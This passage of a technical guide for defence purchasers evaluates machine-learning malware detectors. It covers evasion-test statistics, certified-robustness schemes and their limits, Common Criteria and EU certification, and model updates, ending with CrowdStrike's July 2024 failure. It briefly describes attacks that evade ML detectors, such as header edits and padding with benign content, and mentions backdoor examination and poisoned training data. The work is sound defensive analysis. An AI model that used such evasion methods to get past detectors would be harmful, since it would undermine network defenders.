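| Those 30 evading files against the whole product | 50 | 12 | 24% |

The vendor's figure looked good because the tool had broken most of the malware. Many models treat a malformed file as a sign of malware, so the detector flagged the broken files, and the vendor counted each one as a successful defence.

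The last row is the one to give the authorising official, along with its 95% interval, which runs from about 14% to 37% for 12 files out of 50. The 24% evasion rate can understate the risk from an intelligence service, which can prepare more than one program. If it had five unrelated ones, each with a 24% chance of evading the product, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.76⁵, or about 75%.

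## Proving a limit on what an attacker can change

An evasion test shows that particular attackers failed within a particular budget, but it cannot rule out an attack that nobody tried. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) note in *RS-Del* that, months before a 2018 machine-learning conference, stronger attacks had already defeated six of nine defences accepted for it.

Certified robustness is a proof that covers every possible change within a stated limit, including changes made by attacks that nobody has invented yet.

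Suppose a detector labels a program malicious with a guarantee of 100 bytes. The label will stay the same whichever 100 bytes an attacker changes, even if the attacker knows the model completely and has unlimited computing power. If the attacker changes 101 bytes, the guarantee no longer applies, although the attack may still fail. Testing every altered file is impossible, because there are more than 10³⁰⁸ ways to change 128 bytes. The designer therefore has to build the detector so that a small change can affect only a limited part of its decision.

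### Voting over copies with bytes deleted at random

Huang and colleagues designed a detector that makes many copies of a file and deletes each byte of each copy with probability p. MalConv, a model they trained on shortened files, labels each copy, and the majority label becomes the verdict. With p = 0.995, each copy of a one-megabyte file keeps a different set of about 5,000 bytes.

Suppose an attacker overwrites r bytes of a malicious program. To compare the original with the altered version, delete the same positions from both. If all r altered bytes are among those deleted, the two shortened copies are identical and the model must give them the same label. This happens with probability pʳ. In the other copies, a share of 1 − pʳ, at least one altered byte survives. At worst, every one of those copies switches its vote from malicious to benign. If m is the malicious share of the vote for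 the original program, then:

malicious share after the change ≥ m − (1 − pʳ)

The verdict stays malicious as long as the right-hand side is at least one half, which means:

pʳ ≥ 1.5 − m, so r ≤ ln(1.5 − m) / ln p

This matches the result Huang and colleagues prove. Their proof also covers inserting and deleting bytes, and any mixture of these with overwriting, because overwriting is the worst case for a given number of edits.

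With p = 0.995 and m = 0.99, the limit is 134 bytes. At that size pʳ is 0.511, so the change can move at most 48.9% of the votes, leaving at least 50.1% malicious. One more byte could reduce the share to 49.8%. If m is 0.90, the limit falls to 101 bytes. A unanimous vote gives 138 bytes, the largest guarantee any file can have at this deletion rate when a simple majority decides the verdict.

### Why m has to be a lower bound

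Calculating m exactly would mean labelling a copy for every possible pattern of deletions, and the number of patterns doubles with each byte in the file, so the detector estimates m from a random sample of copies. If 99 of 100 sampled copies are labelled malicious, the true share could easily be below 99%, so the detector uses the 95% lower confidence bound. That bound is about 95.3%, which supports a guarantee of 120 bytes. If 3,960 of 4,000 copies are labelled malicious, the bound rises to about 98.7% and the guarantee to 133 bytes. Using the observed 99% in the formula would give 134 bytes in both cases, but some guarantees calculated this way would be false.

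Huang and colleagues used 1,000 copies to choose the verdict and another 4,000 to calculate the bound at 95% confidence. The procedure can therefore overstate m for up to one file in 20. Raising the confidence to 99.9% would lower m by only about one byte in the example of 3,960 votes, so an assessor has good reason to ask for it.

Sampling causes another problem when the detector is in service, because the proof concerns the exact share of malicious votes but the detector counts only a sample. If an attack brings the exact share down to 50.1%, a sample of 1,000 copies would show a benign majority almost half the time. Operators can prevent this by treating narrow votes as malicious, though this causes some extra false alarms.

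The repeated votes also take time. On a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, 1,000 copies of a one-megabyte file took about nine seconds. The model needed only 0.04 seconds of that, because the copies are short, and unoptimised code for deleting the bytes took the rest. If the illustrative network's four files a second were all that size, they would need about 35 such computers. Calculating a guarantee for every file as well would take five times as many. In one of the experiments, certifying about 13,900 test files took 65 hours of computing, while the unprotected model classified them in five minutes. Better code should greatly reduce these times. An assessor can also calculate guarantees on a test set only, so that the detector in service needs just the 1,000 copies for its verdict.

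### The loss of accuracy

Huang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Sleipnir2, a collection of about 69,500 Windows files. Without protection, the model was 98.9% accurate. With p = 0.995, accuracy fell to 96.5% and the median guarantee was 137 bytes. The model labelled 91% of the files correctly with a guarantee of at least 128 bytes. Deleting more bytes extends the guarantee but leaves less of each file for the model to classify. At p = 0.999, the median guarantee rose to 688 bytes, but accuracy fell to 83.7%.

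The loss was greater on VTFeed, a set of about 278,000 files collected from VirusTotal over two weeks in 2020. Providing a median guarantee of just 68 bytes reduced accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%. VTFeed is probably closer to the files a network receives, so the Sleipnir2 results are too optimistic to base a purchase on.

Both sets of results also depend on a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%. The illustrative network would get 50,000 false alarms a month at that rate, but its analysts can handle only 3,000. A stricter threshold would catch less malware, and the share of malware with a guarantee would probably fall too.

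A detector can give malicious verdicts more protection than benign ones, which makes sense because attackers seldom want a harmless file flagged. Huang and colleagues did this by labelling a file malicious if the underlying model flagged at least 5% of its copies. They made that model stricter to keep false alarms at 0.5%. With p still at 0.995, the median guarantee rose from 137 to 578 bytes for malicious files and fell from 137 to 10 bytes for benign files. The detector still missed about 7% of malware.

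### Voting over separate chunks

The guarantee can cover far more bytes if they all lie in one place. Saha, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *DRSM*, divide the first two megabytes of a file into equal windows. A version of MalConv labels each window separately, and the majority decides, with ties counting as malicious. If each window is w bytes long, a changed block of r bytes can touch at most this many windows:

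Δ = ⌈r / w⌉ + 1

The brackets mean rounding up, and the extra 1 allows for a block that straddles a window boundary. Each switched vote moves from the malicious side to the benign side, so the malicious verdict is safe if it leads by at least 2Δ votes. With eight windows of 256 kilobytes, a block of 255 kilobytes can touch two windows. A malicious verdict of six votes to two would become four to four at worst, and the tie would still count as malicious.

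With eight windows, accuracy fell slightly, from 98.6% to 97.8%, but only 40.9% of the test files had both a correct label and a guarantee against a change to two windows. With 24 windows, that share rose to 54.0%, but accuracy fell to 90.2%. The 24-window guarantee also covers a smaller change, because each window is only about 85 kilobytes long. Some of this weakness is unavoidable, because a change of 255 kilobytes is enough to replace a small malicious program completely with a harmless one, and a detector should label the two differently.

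The proof also assumes that the bytes outside the changed block stay where they were. This is true if an attacker overwrites a block or appends one where the model would otherwise read padding. But inserting a block near the start shifts every later byte and can change the contents of every window. Random deletion avoids this problem because its guarantee counts only the inserted bytes, but the guarantee covers far fewer bytes.

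*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes a related design that trains its model on chunks taken from random positions in a file. The reasoning is that attackers usually insert content at specific places, so removing whole runs of bytes should work better for malware than removing scattered bytes.

### Detectors made robust by their design

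Counting changed bytes may be the wrong way to set the limit, because malware can still work after very large changes. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) instead defines the limit by the kinds of change an attacker can make. A detector is robust against a set of changes if no sequence of them, however long, can turn a malicious verdict into a benign one.

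This guarantee holds because the detector uses only features that the attacker can increase but not reduce, and because its score never falls when a feature rises. For example, a detector might add 0.4 for each section of a program and 0.1 for each function the program imports, and flag any program that scores 3 or more. A malicious program with five sections and 20 imported functions scores 4. The attacker can add more sections and imported functions, but each addition raises the score, so the detector still flags the program.

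The proof requires both features that added content cannot lower and a model whose score cannot fall when a feature rises. The share of a file taken up by a particular byte value is not a safe feature, because adding other bytes lowers it. When Gimenez and colleagues trained a neural network whose score could only rise as its features rose, but gave it the ordinary EMBER features, it withstood attacks on 71.5% of the malware, compared with 82.0% for an unrestricted network.

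Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features that they considered hard to reduce, such as the number of sections and of imported functions. With these features, decision trees whose score could only rise resisted all eight attack methods tested, but their AUC was only 0.762, meaning they ranked about 24% of malicious–benign pairs in the wrong order. Unrestricted trees reached 0.923 with the same features and 0.975 with the EMBER features.

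Better features might reduce this loss. Gimenez and colleagues prove that, given suitable features, any robust detector can be rewritten as a score that only rises, but their proof does not show how to find those features. They built ERDALT to learn them from examples of attacks. It reached an AUC of 0.930, and 96% of its verdicts survived the attacks. They describe ERDALT as only empirically robust, because those examples may not include every change an attacker can make.

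For a defence network, the guarantee's weak point is its assumption about the attacker. Gimenez and colleagues chose features that are hard to reduce without the malware's source code. That choice is reasonable against a criminal who rents malware, but an intelligence service that writes its own has the source code. It can remove an imported function or merge two sections, and the guarantee then no longer applies.

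### Smoothed voting on features

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) also uses voting, but alters a program's features instead of its bytes. Its detector reduces a Windows program to 2,381 numerical features from an earlier version of the EMBER feature set and sorts them into groups of about 50. It makes 50 copies of this list and, in each copy, sets a random fifth of the groups to zero and adds random noise to a tenth of the remaining features. A model labels each copy, and the detector gives the program the majority label.

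The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion, then gives a lower bound q on the majority's true share. Giri and colleagues calculate the guaranteed limit from it:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(q)

Here σ is the typical size of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In the paper's example, 90 of 100 copies vote malicious, q is about 0.78 and σ is 0.3, so R is about 0.23. R is a distance between lists of features (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) and does not correspond to any number of bytes. At this noise level, even a unanimous vote of 50 copies gives a limit of no more than about 0.3. The paper does not describe rescaling the features, several of which are counts. Without rescaling, adding a single section changes a count by 1, which exceeds the limit.

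A more basic problem with the proof is that its formula comes from work on images that adds noise to every input number, while this detector adds noise to only a few. An invented model with one feature shows why this matters. The model labels a program malicious when the feature is below 0.5, and the program's value is 0.495. The feature stays unaltered in 72% of copies, becomes zero in 20% and receives noise in 8%. About 96% of the copies vote malicious, for which the formula gives a limit of about 0.23. If an attacker raises the value by 0.01, to 0.505, the unaltered copies all switch and only about 24% vote malicious. A change well within the supposed limit has reversed the verdict, so an assessor should not accept R as a guarantee.

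The experiments also give little support for the method as a defence. Accuracy on ordinary files rose slightly, from 99.75% to 99.81%. Giri and colleagues then altered malware with PyMetaEngine, a tool that rewrites a program's instructions while preserving what the program does. The unprotected model still detected 99.80% of the altered malware and the protected one 99.86%, so the method had almost no evasion to prevent. The two models differed clearly only when the researchers also added random noise to the features. The protected model had trained on similar noise, and the noise was random rather than chosen by an attacker to cause an error.

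| Method | Change covered | Bytes or features | Performance without and with protection | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion, Huang and colleagues | Any edits up to a median of 137 bytes | File bytes | 98.9% and 96.5% accuracy | About 69,500 Windows files; a second test used about 278,000 |
| Eight windows, Saha and colleagues | One block of up to 255 kilobytes, for 40.9% of test files | File bytes | 98.6% and 97.8% accuracy | Training files from several years; test files from a 2022 collection of 31,000 |
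| Score that only rises, Gimenez and colleagues | Any number of changes that cannot reduce a feature | Features; covers real files only if the assumption about the attacker is true | AUC of 0.923 and 0.762 | 67,000 malicious and 16,611 benign Windows files |
| Noise on features, Giri and colleagues | A claimed distance of up to about 0.3, which the method does not prove | Features | 99.75% and 99.81% accuracy | 26,452 malicious Windows files, with benign files from several sources |

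### How useful the guarantees are

Huang and colleagues measured how many bytes published attacks change. Two attacks that alter a program's header changed medians of 17 and 58 bytes, well within 137 bytes, the largest guarantee that a simple majority vote can give at p = 0.995. An attack that moves pieces of code changed about 17,000 bytes, one that fills unused space changed about 35,000, and one that adds content from benign programs changed 2.1 million. The last figure is roughly 15,000 times the 137-byte guarantee and more than 3,000 times the median guarantee of 578 bytes that malicious files reached with the lower voting threshold.

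Random deletion had mixed results against attacks that exceeded the limit. In tests with p = 0.97, the code-moving attack succeeded against 74.5% of VTFeed malware, compared with 94.1% for the unprotected model. The attack that adds benign content succeeded against all the VTFeed malware, compared with 76.2% without protection. Huang and colleagues suggest that large additions can overwhelm the signs of malice. The added content makes up most of the surviving bytes in each copy, so it can influence nearly every vote.

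Huang and colleagues reply that the number of changed bytes is a reasonable measure of effort for attacks that make many small edits, because each round of the attack changes more bytes. They add that the guarantee is conservative, since many of the altered files it covers would not run. Both points are fair for attacks on headers or individual instructions, but they are weak for an attacker who can add a megabyte of unused content with almost no effort. Huang and colleagues accept that large changes remain an open challenge.

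Saha and colleagues also concede that no model can provide absolute defence and say they aimed to make attacks harder. Huang and colleagues object that many published attacks can easily break the one-block assumption. Saha and colleagues did test attacks that scatter changes through a file. One such attack succeeded 89.5% of the time against ordinary MalConv and between 1% and 42% of the time against the protected versions, an improvement shown by testing rather than by proof.

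A guaranteed verdict can also be wrong. If the detector labels most copies of a malicious program benign, the same calculation guarantees that small changes will not alter that label. When a new file gets a benign verdict with a guarantee of 130 bytes, analysts learn that similar files would get the same label, but not that the file is safe. The guarantee is more useful before deployment, when an assessor can apply it to known malware and report how much the detector catches with a guarantee that small changes will not alter the verdict.

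The proof covers only the model's vote. A malicious file on the allowlist never reaches the model, and an intruder who stops the agent prevents the vote. The proof may also use a lower threshold than the product does. If the product blocks a file only when 90% of the votes are malicious, proving that the share stays above 50% does not guarantee that the product will block it. Random deletion can't protect the sandbox stage either, because a program with most of its bytes missing will not usually run.

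An assessor who receives a claim of certified robustness should ask what share of recent malware the detector catches and is certified to keep catching after a stated kind and size of change, at the threshold the network will use. If the share is 80 of 100 programs for changes of up to 128 bytes, an attacker who can change only a header has little room to evade detection. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who can add a megabyte, so the assessor still needs the evasion rate from a test of the whole product.

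## What a product certificate covers

A vendor may offer an assessor a Common Criteria certificate as evidence about a detector. The certificate shows that an approved laboratory examined a named version of the product against published requirements. Whether it is evidence that the product catches malware depends on which requirements the vendor chose and how the laboratory tested them.

### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

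The Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is an international standard for stating a product's security requirements and checking that the product meets them. In the United States, the NSA's National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) oversees these evaluations. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* (2025) describes the steps.

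The vendor first picks one of nine approved commercial laboratories. Together they choose one or more protection profiles, the published requirements for a type of product. They then write a security target, which states the requirements for this product and which parts the laboratory will examine. The laboratory checks the product against the target, searches public records for known flaws and tests for them. NIAP reviews the laboratory's report, issues the certificate and adds the product to its Product Compliant List.

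Suppose a profile requires a product to alert an authorised user to suspicious activity. The security target might specify that version 7 of a detector does this by showing an alert with a severity score on a web dashboard. The laboratory triggers an alert and checks that both appear. The certificate then confirms that version 7 can show such an alert, but not how often it does so when malware arrives.

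As of July 2025, 35 countries belonged to an arrangement for recognising one another's certificates, so vendors don't have to repeat the evaluation in each country. But a purchaser who accepts a foreign certificate also accepts the vendor's choice of profile and the limits set in the security target.

### The American purchasing rule

Policy 11 of the Committee on National Security Systems, last reissued on 28 February 2025, requires government departments and agencies to choose commercial products from NIAP's list to protect national security systems. From January 2001, an earlier version gave preference to evaluated products, and from July 2002 it required them. The rule covers the illustrative network's malware detector.

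The White House did not name Policy 11 when it ordered the review of the committee's policies, and by early October no published decision had changed or withdrawn the policy. NSA's *CSfC Components List*, a catalogue of commercial products for protecting classified data, still has a column for compliance with it, which suggests the policy remains in use, although a catalogue can lag behind a policy change. The assessor should check the policy's status again before signing a contract.

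### A certificate that left out the main function

The vendor's choice of profile can leave a product's main function untested. Ivanti markets Connect Secure as a virtual private network (VPN), which gives remote users an encrypted connection to an organisation's network. But Ivanti had it evaluated against the profile for network devices instead of the one for VPNs. NIAP certified the product on 23 February 2024 without any test of the VPN, and NIAP's public list did not make the omission clear.

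This was unusual, because more than 97% of the VPN products on the list had been evaluated against the VPN profile. After the inspector general raised the problem, NIAP changed its policy in February 2025 to require a profile that covers the product's core feature. It also agreed to list each product's tested and untested features by February 2026.

In the same case, the laboratory searched for known flaws in Connect Secure on 5 October 2023. On 10 January 2024 Ivanti disclosed two serious flaws in it and a related product, and on 29 January the NSA issued an emergency directive about them. The laboratory searched again on 6 February and did limited retesting, but Ivanti disclosed a fifth flaw two days later. NIAP still certified both products, because its process did not require officials to look for newer flaws or for directives against a product.

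The DoD Office of Inspector General told NIAP about the problem in May 2024, but both products were still on the list at the end of July 2025. NIAP then removed the versions it had certified in 2024 but kept the newer versions certified in June 2025. It has since agreed to check for new flaws and directives before certifying a product. Even so, an assessor should repeat both checks on the day of purchase.

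### The module for endpoint detection and response

NIAP's *PP-Module for Endpoint Detection and Response (EDR)* is the American document that comes closest to covering malware detectors. As a module, it adds requirements to a broader protection profile. Version 1.0, published in 2020, expired on 29 March 2026, according to its entry in sec-certs, an open index of security certifications. Version 2.0 is dated 13 January 2026.

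The module covers the central server that collects data from workstations, displays alerts and sends commands. The agent on each workstation has a separate module, and both build on NIAP's profile for application software. An evaluation of the full product therefore uses three documents. The evaluation excludes the server's operating system, database and cloud platform, as well as threat feeds and file-reputation services. If a detector gets many of its verdicts from the vendor's cloud, the certificate may not cover much of the product's malware detection.

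Version 2.0 adds two threats to those in the application profile: an attacker who guesses or steals login details, and someone who changes the product's configuration, perhaps to hide malicious activity from other administrators. Malware that the detector fails to recognise is not one of the added threats. NIAP justifies even the alert requirement as a defence against misconfiguration, on the grounds that alerts help authorised users manage the system.

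The table sets version 2.0's main requirements beside the tests that laboratories carried out under version 1.0.

| Function | Requirement in version 2.0 | Laboratory test in version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Collect each workstation's system details, logins, new processes, loaded software libraries and the names of new files | Log in with two accounts, start a known program, create a document, and check that the server receives accurate data |
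| Alerts | Show potentially unauthorised activity with a severity rating and a timeline, and export alerts in a standard format | Perform three scripted actions on Windows or two on Linux, check for alerts, then inspect and export an alert |
| Records | Log dashboard logins, commands to agents, configuration changes and agents joining or leaving | Perform these actions and check the log |
| Access | Authenticate users and separate administrators, analysts and read-only users | Try correct and incorrect login details, and try each function in each role |
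| Management | Set how long to keep data, show whether an agent is connected, and let analysts suppress alerts about listed items | Disconnect a workstation and check that the dashboard shows it, then suppress alerts about a file that had triggered one |

Version 2.0 also requires encrypted connections between the server and its agents. Analysts must be able to stop a process and either isolate a workstation or quarantine a malicious file. Digital signatures on the server's commands are optional, but a purchaser should ask for them, because an intruder who could forge commands might stop programs on all 50,000 workstations.

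These requirements matter for the host security described earlier. For example, the disconnection test shows that operators can find an agent that has stopped reporting. If someone reads the configuration log, it can reveal an intruder who has suppressed alerts about a malicious file.

### What the alert tests measure

The three Windows actions in version 1.0 are fetching a program from another computer, misusing a system tool to start a different program, and scheduling a program to run later. The Linux actions are copying a remote file and installing a recurring job that connects to an outside address. Intruders do similar things, so the test shows that the server can recognise some suspicious behaviour and alert an analyst, which is more informative than checking for an alert on the standard test file.

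However, a vendor could earn the certificate by writing one fixed rule for each action, even if the trained model did not work and the product missed all of the illustrative network's 100 malicious files a month. A product that raised an alert about every file could also pass the alert tests, because they do not count alerts on benign software.

Three successes would be weak evidence of the detection rate even if the laboratory had drawn the actions at random from real attacks. A product with detection rate D passes all three with probability D³, which is above 5% whenever D is above about 0.37. Passing all three therefore could not rule out a detector that misses more than 60% of attacks.

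Version 2.0 does not set a minimum detection rate or a limit on false alarms. It does not require resistance to evasion or mention training data. The version 1.0 tests for alerts and data collection do not measure any of these either. The revision history describes version 2.0 only as a conversion to the 2022 edition of the Common Criteria, so the tests have probably changed little.

A vendor cannot add an evaluation of its detection rate, because NIAP requires "exact conformance". The security target must contain the module's requirements and may include only the options the module permits. This makes certificates easier to compare, but a vendor with a good detector cannot use the same certificate to prove that its detector is better.

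### The older profile for anti-virus software

An earlier US government profile, for anti-virus applications on workstations (version 1.2, 2007), did treat malware as the main threat. It listed as threats viruses that arrive through a network or on removable media. Products had to scan memory and files for viruses with known signatures, act on infected files, for instance by quarantining them, and alert users and administrators.

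The anti-virus profile was therefore closer to what the illustrative network needs, but it did not set a minimum share of viruses that a product had to detect. Its requirement was also based on known signatures, which leaves out new malware. The newer EDR module no longer depends on signatures, and it covers investigation and response, which the older profile barely addressed. A certificate under either document does not establish the product's detection rate.

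### What ESET's certificate covers

ESET announced that version 12 of its Endpoint Security product had earned Common Criteria certification. In the announcement, ESET names one set of requirements, the protection profile for application software, which it says covers how an application protects data, manages updates, handles cryptography and withstands attacks. ESET does not mention the EDR module there.

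NIAP wrote the application profile for software in general, so a word processor could go through the same evaluation. Under version 1.4, from 2021, the laboratory checks, for example, whether an application stores passwords safely, verifies the signature on its updates and uses the operating system's protections against memory attacks. It also runs a virus scanner, but only on the application's own files, to check that the application is not malicious.

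For the illustrative network, ESET's certificate would support the claim that the product is a well-built application, which matters for software with high privileges on every workstation. It would not help an assessor choose between ESET's model and a competitor's. That choice has to be based on the detection tests described earlier. ESET says that certification strengthens its position in tenders, so a purchaser who scores bids should credit the certificate as evidence of secure software, but not of better detection.

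### How France certifies detection products

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, offers a shorter evaluation called first-level security certification (CSPN in French). A laboratory has a fixed amount of time, normally about 25 person-days, or 35 if it must also examine cryptography. It checks that the product does what the security target claims and spends part of the time trying to defeat the product's protections. The French company HarfangLab obtained this certificate for its EDR product in 2020.

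A fixed budget of 25 days makes the cost predictable and lets the testers follow a promising attack, but it has to cover the whole product, including installation, logins, communications and self-protection. Here too, detection is tested only if the security target includes it. Even then, a few days of attempts could expose an obvious weakness but would not be enough to measure a false-alarm rate of 0.03% or match the effort of an intelligence service.

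ANSSI also grants a qualification, which adds an assessment of the supplier and of whether the product suits government needs. In 2019 it qualified network detection systems from Thales and Gatewatcher, and French law requires operators of vital infrastructure to use qualified detection systems. Qualification is closer to what a defence purchaser needs because it covers the supplier as well as the software, but it does not replace a test on the purchaser's own files.

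### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027, but the duty to report flaws that attackers are exploiting applies from 11 September 2026. Software that "searches for, removes, or quarantines malicious software" falls in class I of the act's "important" products. Vendors of class I products can assess their own compliance if they fully apply recognised European standards or hold a suitable European certificate. Otherwise, an outside body must take part in the assessment.

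Intrusion detection systems are in class II, which always requires outside assessment or certification. A product's core function determines its class, so an EDR vendor may have to argue about which category its product fits.

The act requires vendors to ship products without known exploitable flaws, provide security updates and keep an inventory of software components. They must also protect the integrity of programs, data and configuration, which could plausibly cover a detector's model file and the list of files it skips. None of the act's general requirements sets a minimum detection rate. If European rules ever set one, it will probably be in the technical standards that support the act.

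The act excludes products developed or modified exclusively for national security or defence, and products designed specifically to process classified information. A commercial detector stays covered when a defence ministry buys it, but a version with a model built only for a defence network might count as modified exclusively for defence. The purchaser would then need to write into the contract the protections it had lost, such as flaw reporting and a guaranteed period of updates.

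### Whether the EU AI Act treats malware detectors as high-risk

Alevcan and colleagues, whose attacks on a research model appeared earlier, claim that some malware classifiers fall into "high-risk categories for cybersecurity applications" under Annex III of the EU AI Act. They argue that these classifiers will have to pass tests against adversarial attacks. They cite an introductory web article by the European Parliament for the categories, not the act itself.

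Annex III lists uses such as biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, but has no category for cybersecurity. The infrastructure entry covers AI used as a safety component in managing digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under Recital 55, a safety component directly protects physical infrastructure or people's health and property, and components meant "solely for cybersecurity purposes" do not qualify.

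This also undermines the paper's more specific claim that intrusion detectors for energy control systems fall "squarely" within the infrastructure category. A detector that only looks for malware at a power station would normally fall outside that category, but a system that also shut down a turbine to prevent an explosion might qualify, because it would no longer serve cybersecurity alone. A recital guides interpretation but has less force than an article, so a court could still set the boundary somewhat differently.

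Alevcan and colleagues' account of what high-risk status would involve is better supported. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against poisoned data and inputs designed to deceive the model. It does not prescribe a particular attack test or pass mark.

Because of recital 55 and the act's defence exclusion, an assessor cannot assume that European law required the vendor to test its model against evasion.

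### Should certification test the model?

Purchasers have good reason to want certification to include tests of the model. American agencies must buy from NIAP's list, and many officials will reasonably assume that a certified malware detector detects malware well. One independent test could also serve hundreds of purchasers, few of whom can collect thousands of recent malicious files or hire people to attack a model. The laboratories already use scripted actions to trigger alerts, so testing on real malware and benign software would extend what they do now.

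Frequent model updates are a serious obstacle to certifying a detection rate. In the Ivanti case, 141 days passed between the laboratory's first search for flaws and the certificate. A vendor that released a new model every week would have released about 20 in that time. The certified detection rate would describe a model that customers no longer ran, measured on malware several months old.

Vendors could also prepare for the test, because anyone can read the actions in version 1.0 and write rules for them. Hidden files that change each month would make this harder, but they would conflict with mutual recognition, which works best when laboratories in different countries can repeat the same test and get the same result. Each laboratory that held the hidden files would also add to the risk of a leak. Certification would also have to measure false alarms, which the alert tests in version 1.0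 do not.

Cost and delay could leave purchasers with fewer products. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a Pentagon programme for certifying contractors' own security, offers a rough comparison. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports an official estimate of $593,800 per certification for small businesses that need an outside assessment. The Pentagon suspended the outside-assessment requirement in 2026, citing prohibitive costs. Testing a model is different work, but even at a tenth of that estimate, monthly retests would cost a vendor about $710,000 a year, which large vendors could absorb more easily than small ones.

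Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said of the same programme that "compliance doesn't equal security" and described compliance as a check at one point in time. Her warning is fair for a certified detection rate, but it has less force against certifying features that stay the same when the model changes.

It would make sense for the certificate to cover those stable features. A laboratory could check that the product verifies a model's signature before loading it, lets the customer hold back a new model, and logs changes to thresholds and unchecked files. It could also check that the vendor records where its training data came from and tests each model before release. An independent body could separately publish detection, false-alarm and evasion rates, each with its date and model version. The final TrojAI report proposes a dedicated testing body, which could publish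 these rates and also look for backdoors.

### Questions for the purchaser

The certificate itself is short, so most of the answers are in the security target, the laboratory's report and the administrator's guide.

1. Which product version did the laboratory test, and does the security target identify the model file? A newer version may need new evidence.
2. Which profiles and modules did the vendor choose? An application-software profile alone does not cover alerts, data collection or response.
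3. Which parts did the evaluation leave out? Ask specifically about the workstation agent, the vendor's cloud, threat feeds and any language model that examines alerts.
4. Which options did the vendor include, such as signed commands to agents?
5. Did the laboratory run the alert tests itself? NIAP allowed laboratories to watch the developer's own tests instead, as long as they confirmed that the tests met its instructions.
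6. When did the laboratory last search for known flaws? Look for later disclosures and for any directive against the product.
7. Which settings did the laboratory use? If the network needs different ones, someone has to repeat the affected tests.
8. Who measured the detection, false-alarm and evasion rates, and on which model? If the vendor answers only with the certificate, the assessor still needs those measurements.

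## Keeping the assurance valid after updates

A test result, an attestation and a certificate each describe one version of a detector. If the vendor sends a new model the day after an official authorises the detector, the evidence no longer describes what runs on the workstations. Refusing every update would keep the evidence valid, but the detector would get worse as attackers changed their malware.

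### How quickly a detector loses accuracy

A detector loses accuracy as new files drift from its training data, and attackers cause much of this drift deliberately. Saul and colleagues note that malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools.

*EXE-Bench* measured how much performance detectors trained on Windows files from 2017 or earlier lost over several years. On 125,921 files dated 2019 to 2022, a decision-tree model with EMBER features had an average F1 score of 0.78, down from an initial 0.99. MalConv's score fell from 0.99 to 0.52. These figures probably overstate the effect of time, because the initial scores came from a random split and the later files came from a different collection. The best models' scores also fluctuated between four-month periods instead of falling steadily, perhaps because some files carried false dates or some periods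 had few files.

Over shorter periods the loss can be small. Joyce and colleagues concluded that their features withstood drift well on files that appeared 1 to 12 weeks after the training data ended. Their model did worse on 2,709 malicious files from 75 families that were absent from training. A measure based on the share of alerts that were correct fell from 0.997 to 0.899, partly because malware made up under 1% of that test instead of half. Kan and colleagues trained a similar model on only three months of files, and its F1 averaged 0.80 over the next 21 months.

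A good feature-based model that is a few weeks old should therefore still catch most common malware, and the main reason to update it sooner is to catch new families. However, *FARM* (2026) warns that very frequent updates may leave too little new data to learn from, while rare ones can miss important changes. Saul and colleagues add that experts have to label the new files, which is slow and expensive.

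### What each kind of update invalidates

An update can change the program, the model, the detection content (signatures, behaviour rules and lists of files that pass unchecked) or the threshold, and each change affects different evidence.

| Update | Evidence to renew | Evidence that usually remains valid |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Host-security tests, expected hashes and the product certificate; error rates too if the code that extracts features has changed | Supplier checks and, if the model file is the same, its backdoor examination |
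| Model | Detection, false-alarm and evasion rates, certified robustness, the backdoor examination, the threshold and the model's expected hash | Tests of logins, logs and protection against shutdown |
| Detection content | The whole product's error and evasion rates, its stability, and the expected hashes of the content files | Tests of the model alone |
| Threshold | Every rate measured at the old threshold, and the expected hash of the settings | The backdoor examination and the model's AUC |

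A threshold change is the easiest update to check. If the assessor kept the score of every test file, they can recalculate the detection and false-alarm rates in seconds. A model update takes more work to check, partly because it changes what a score means. A threshold of 0.995 might flag 0.03% of benign files with the old model and 0.1% with the new one, so the assessor has to set the threshold again.

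Vendors package these changes differently. CrowdStrike builds its on-device AI models into each release of its agent and sends behaviour rules separately from the cloud. Help Net Security's *Elastic Defend now covers 800+ vulnerable drivers* (2026) describes a faster system at the security company Elastic that monitors three public sources for drivers with known flaws, then writes and deploys detection rules automatically. Customers don't have to install an update or change a setting. The speed helps because attackers learn about a flawed driver on the day it becomes public, but new rules can take effect before anyone on the customer's network has tested them. Elastic publishes every rule, so operators can examine them afterwards.

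Hashing files on the workstation will not reveal a change to a model in the vendor's cloud. A purchaser that uses cloud verdicts should require the vendor to include the model's version number with each verdict.

### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent new detection content to Windows computers running its Falcon product, and many of them crashed and kept restarting. Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million devices, under 1% of all Windows devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*.

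CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to an agent release in February. That release added a type of rule for detecting attacks that misuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. The definition of the rule type listed 21 input fields, but the agent supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for five months because every rule accepted any value in field 21, so the agent never had to read it. One of the two rules CrowdStrike sent on 19 July required a specific value there. The agent tried to read a twenty-first value, went past the end of the list and crashed. This code ran in the kernel, so Windows crashed too.

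Several checks had missed the mismatch. The tool that built the agent did not compare the number of fields with the number of values. All 12 automated test cases accepted any value in field 21, and a stress test passed. CrowdStrike's validation program examined the new rules but was written on the assumption that the agent would supply 21 values. CrowdStrike did not run those particular rules in the agent itself before releasing them, and it released them without the staged rollout that it later introduced.

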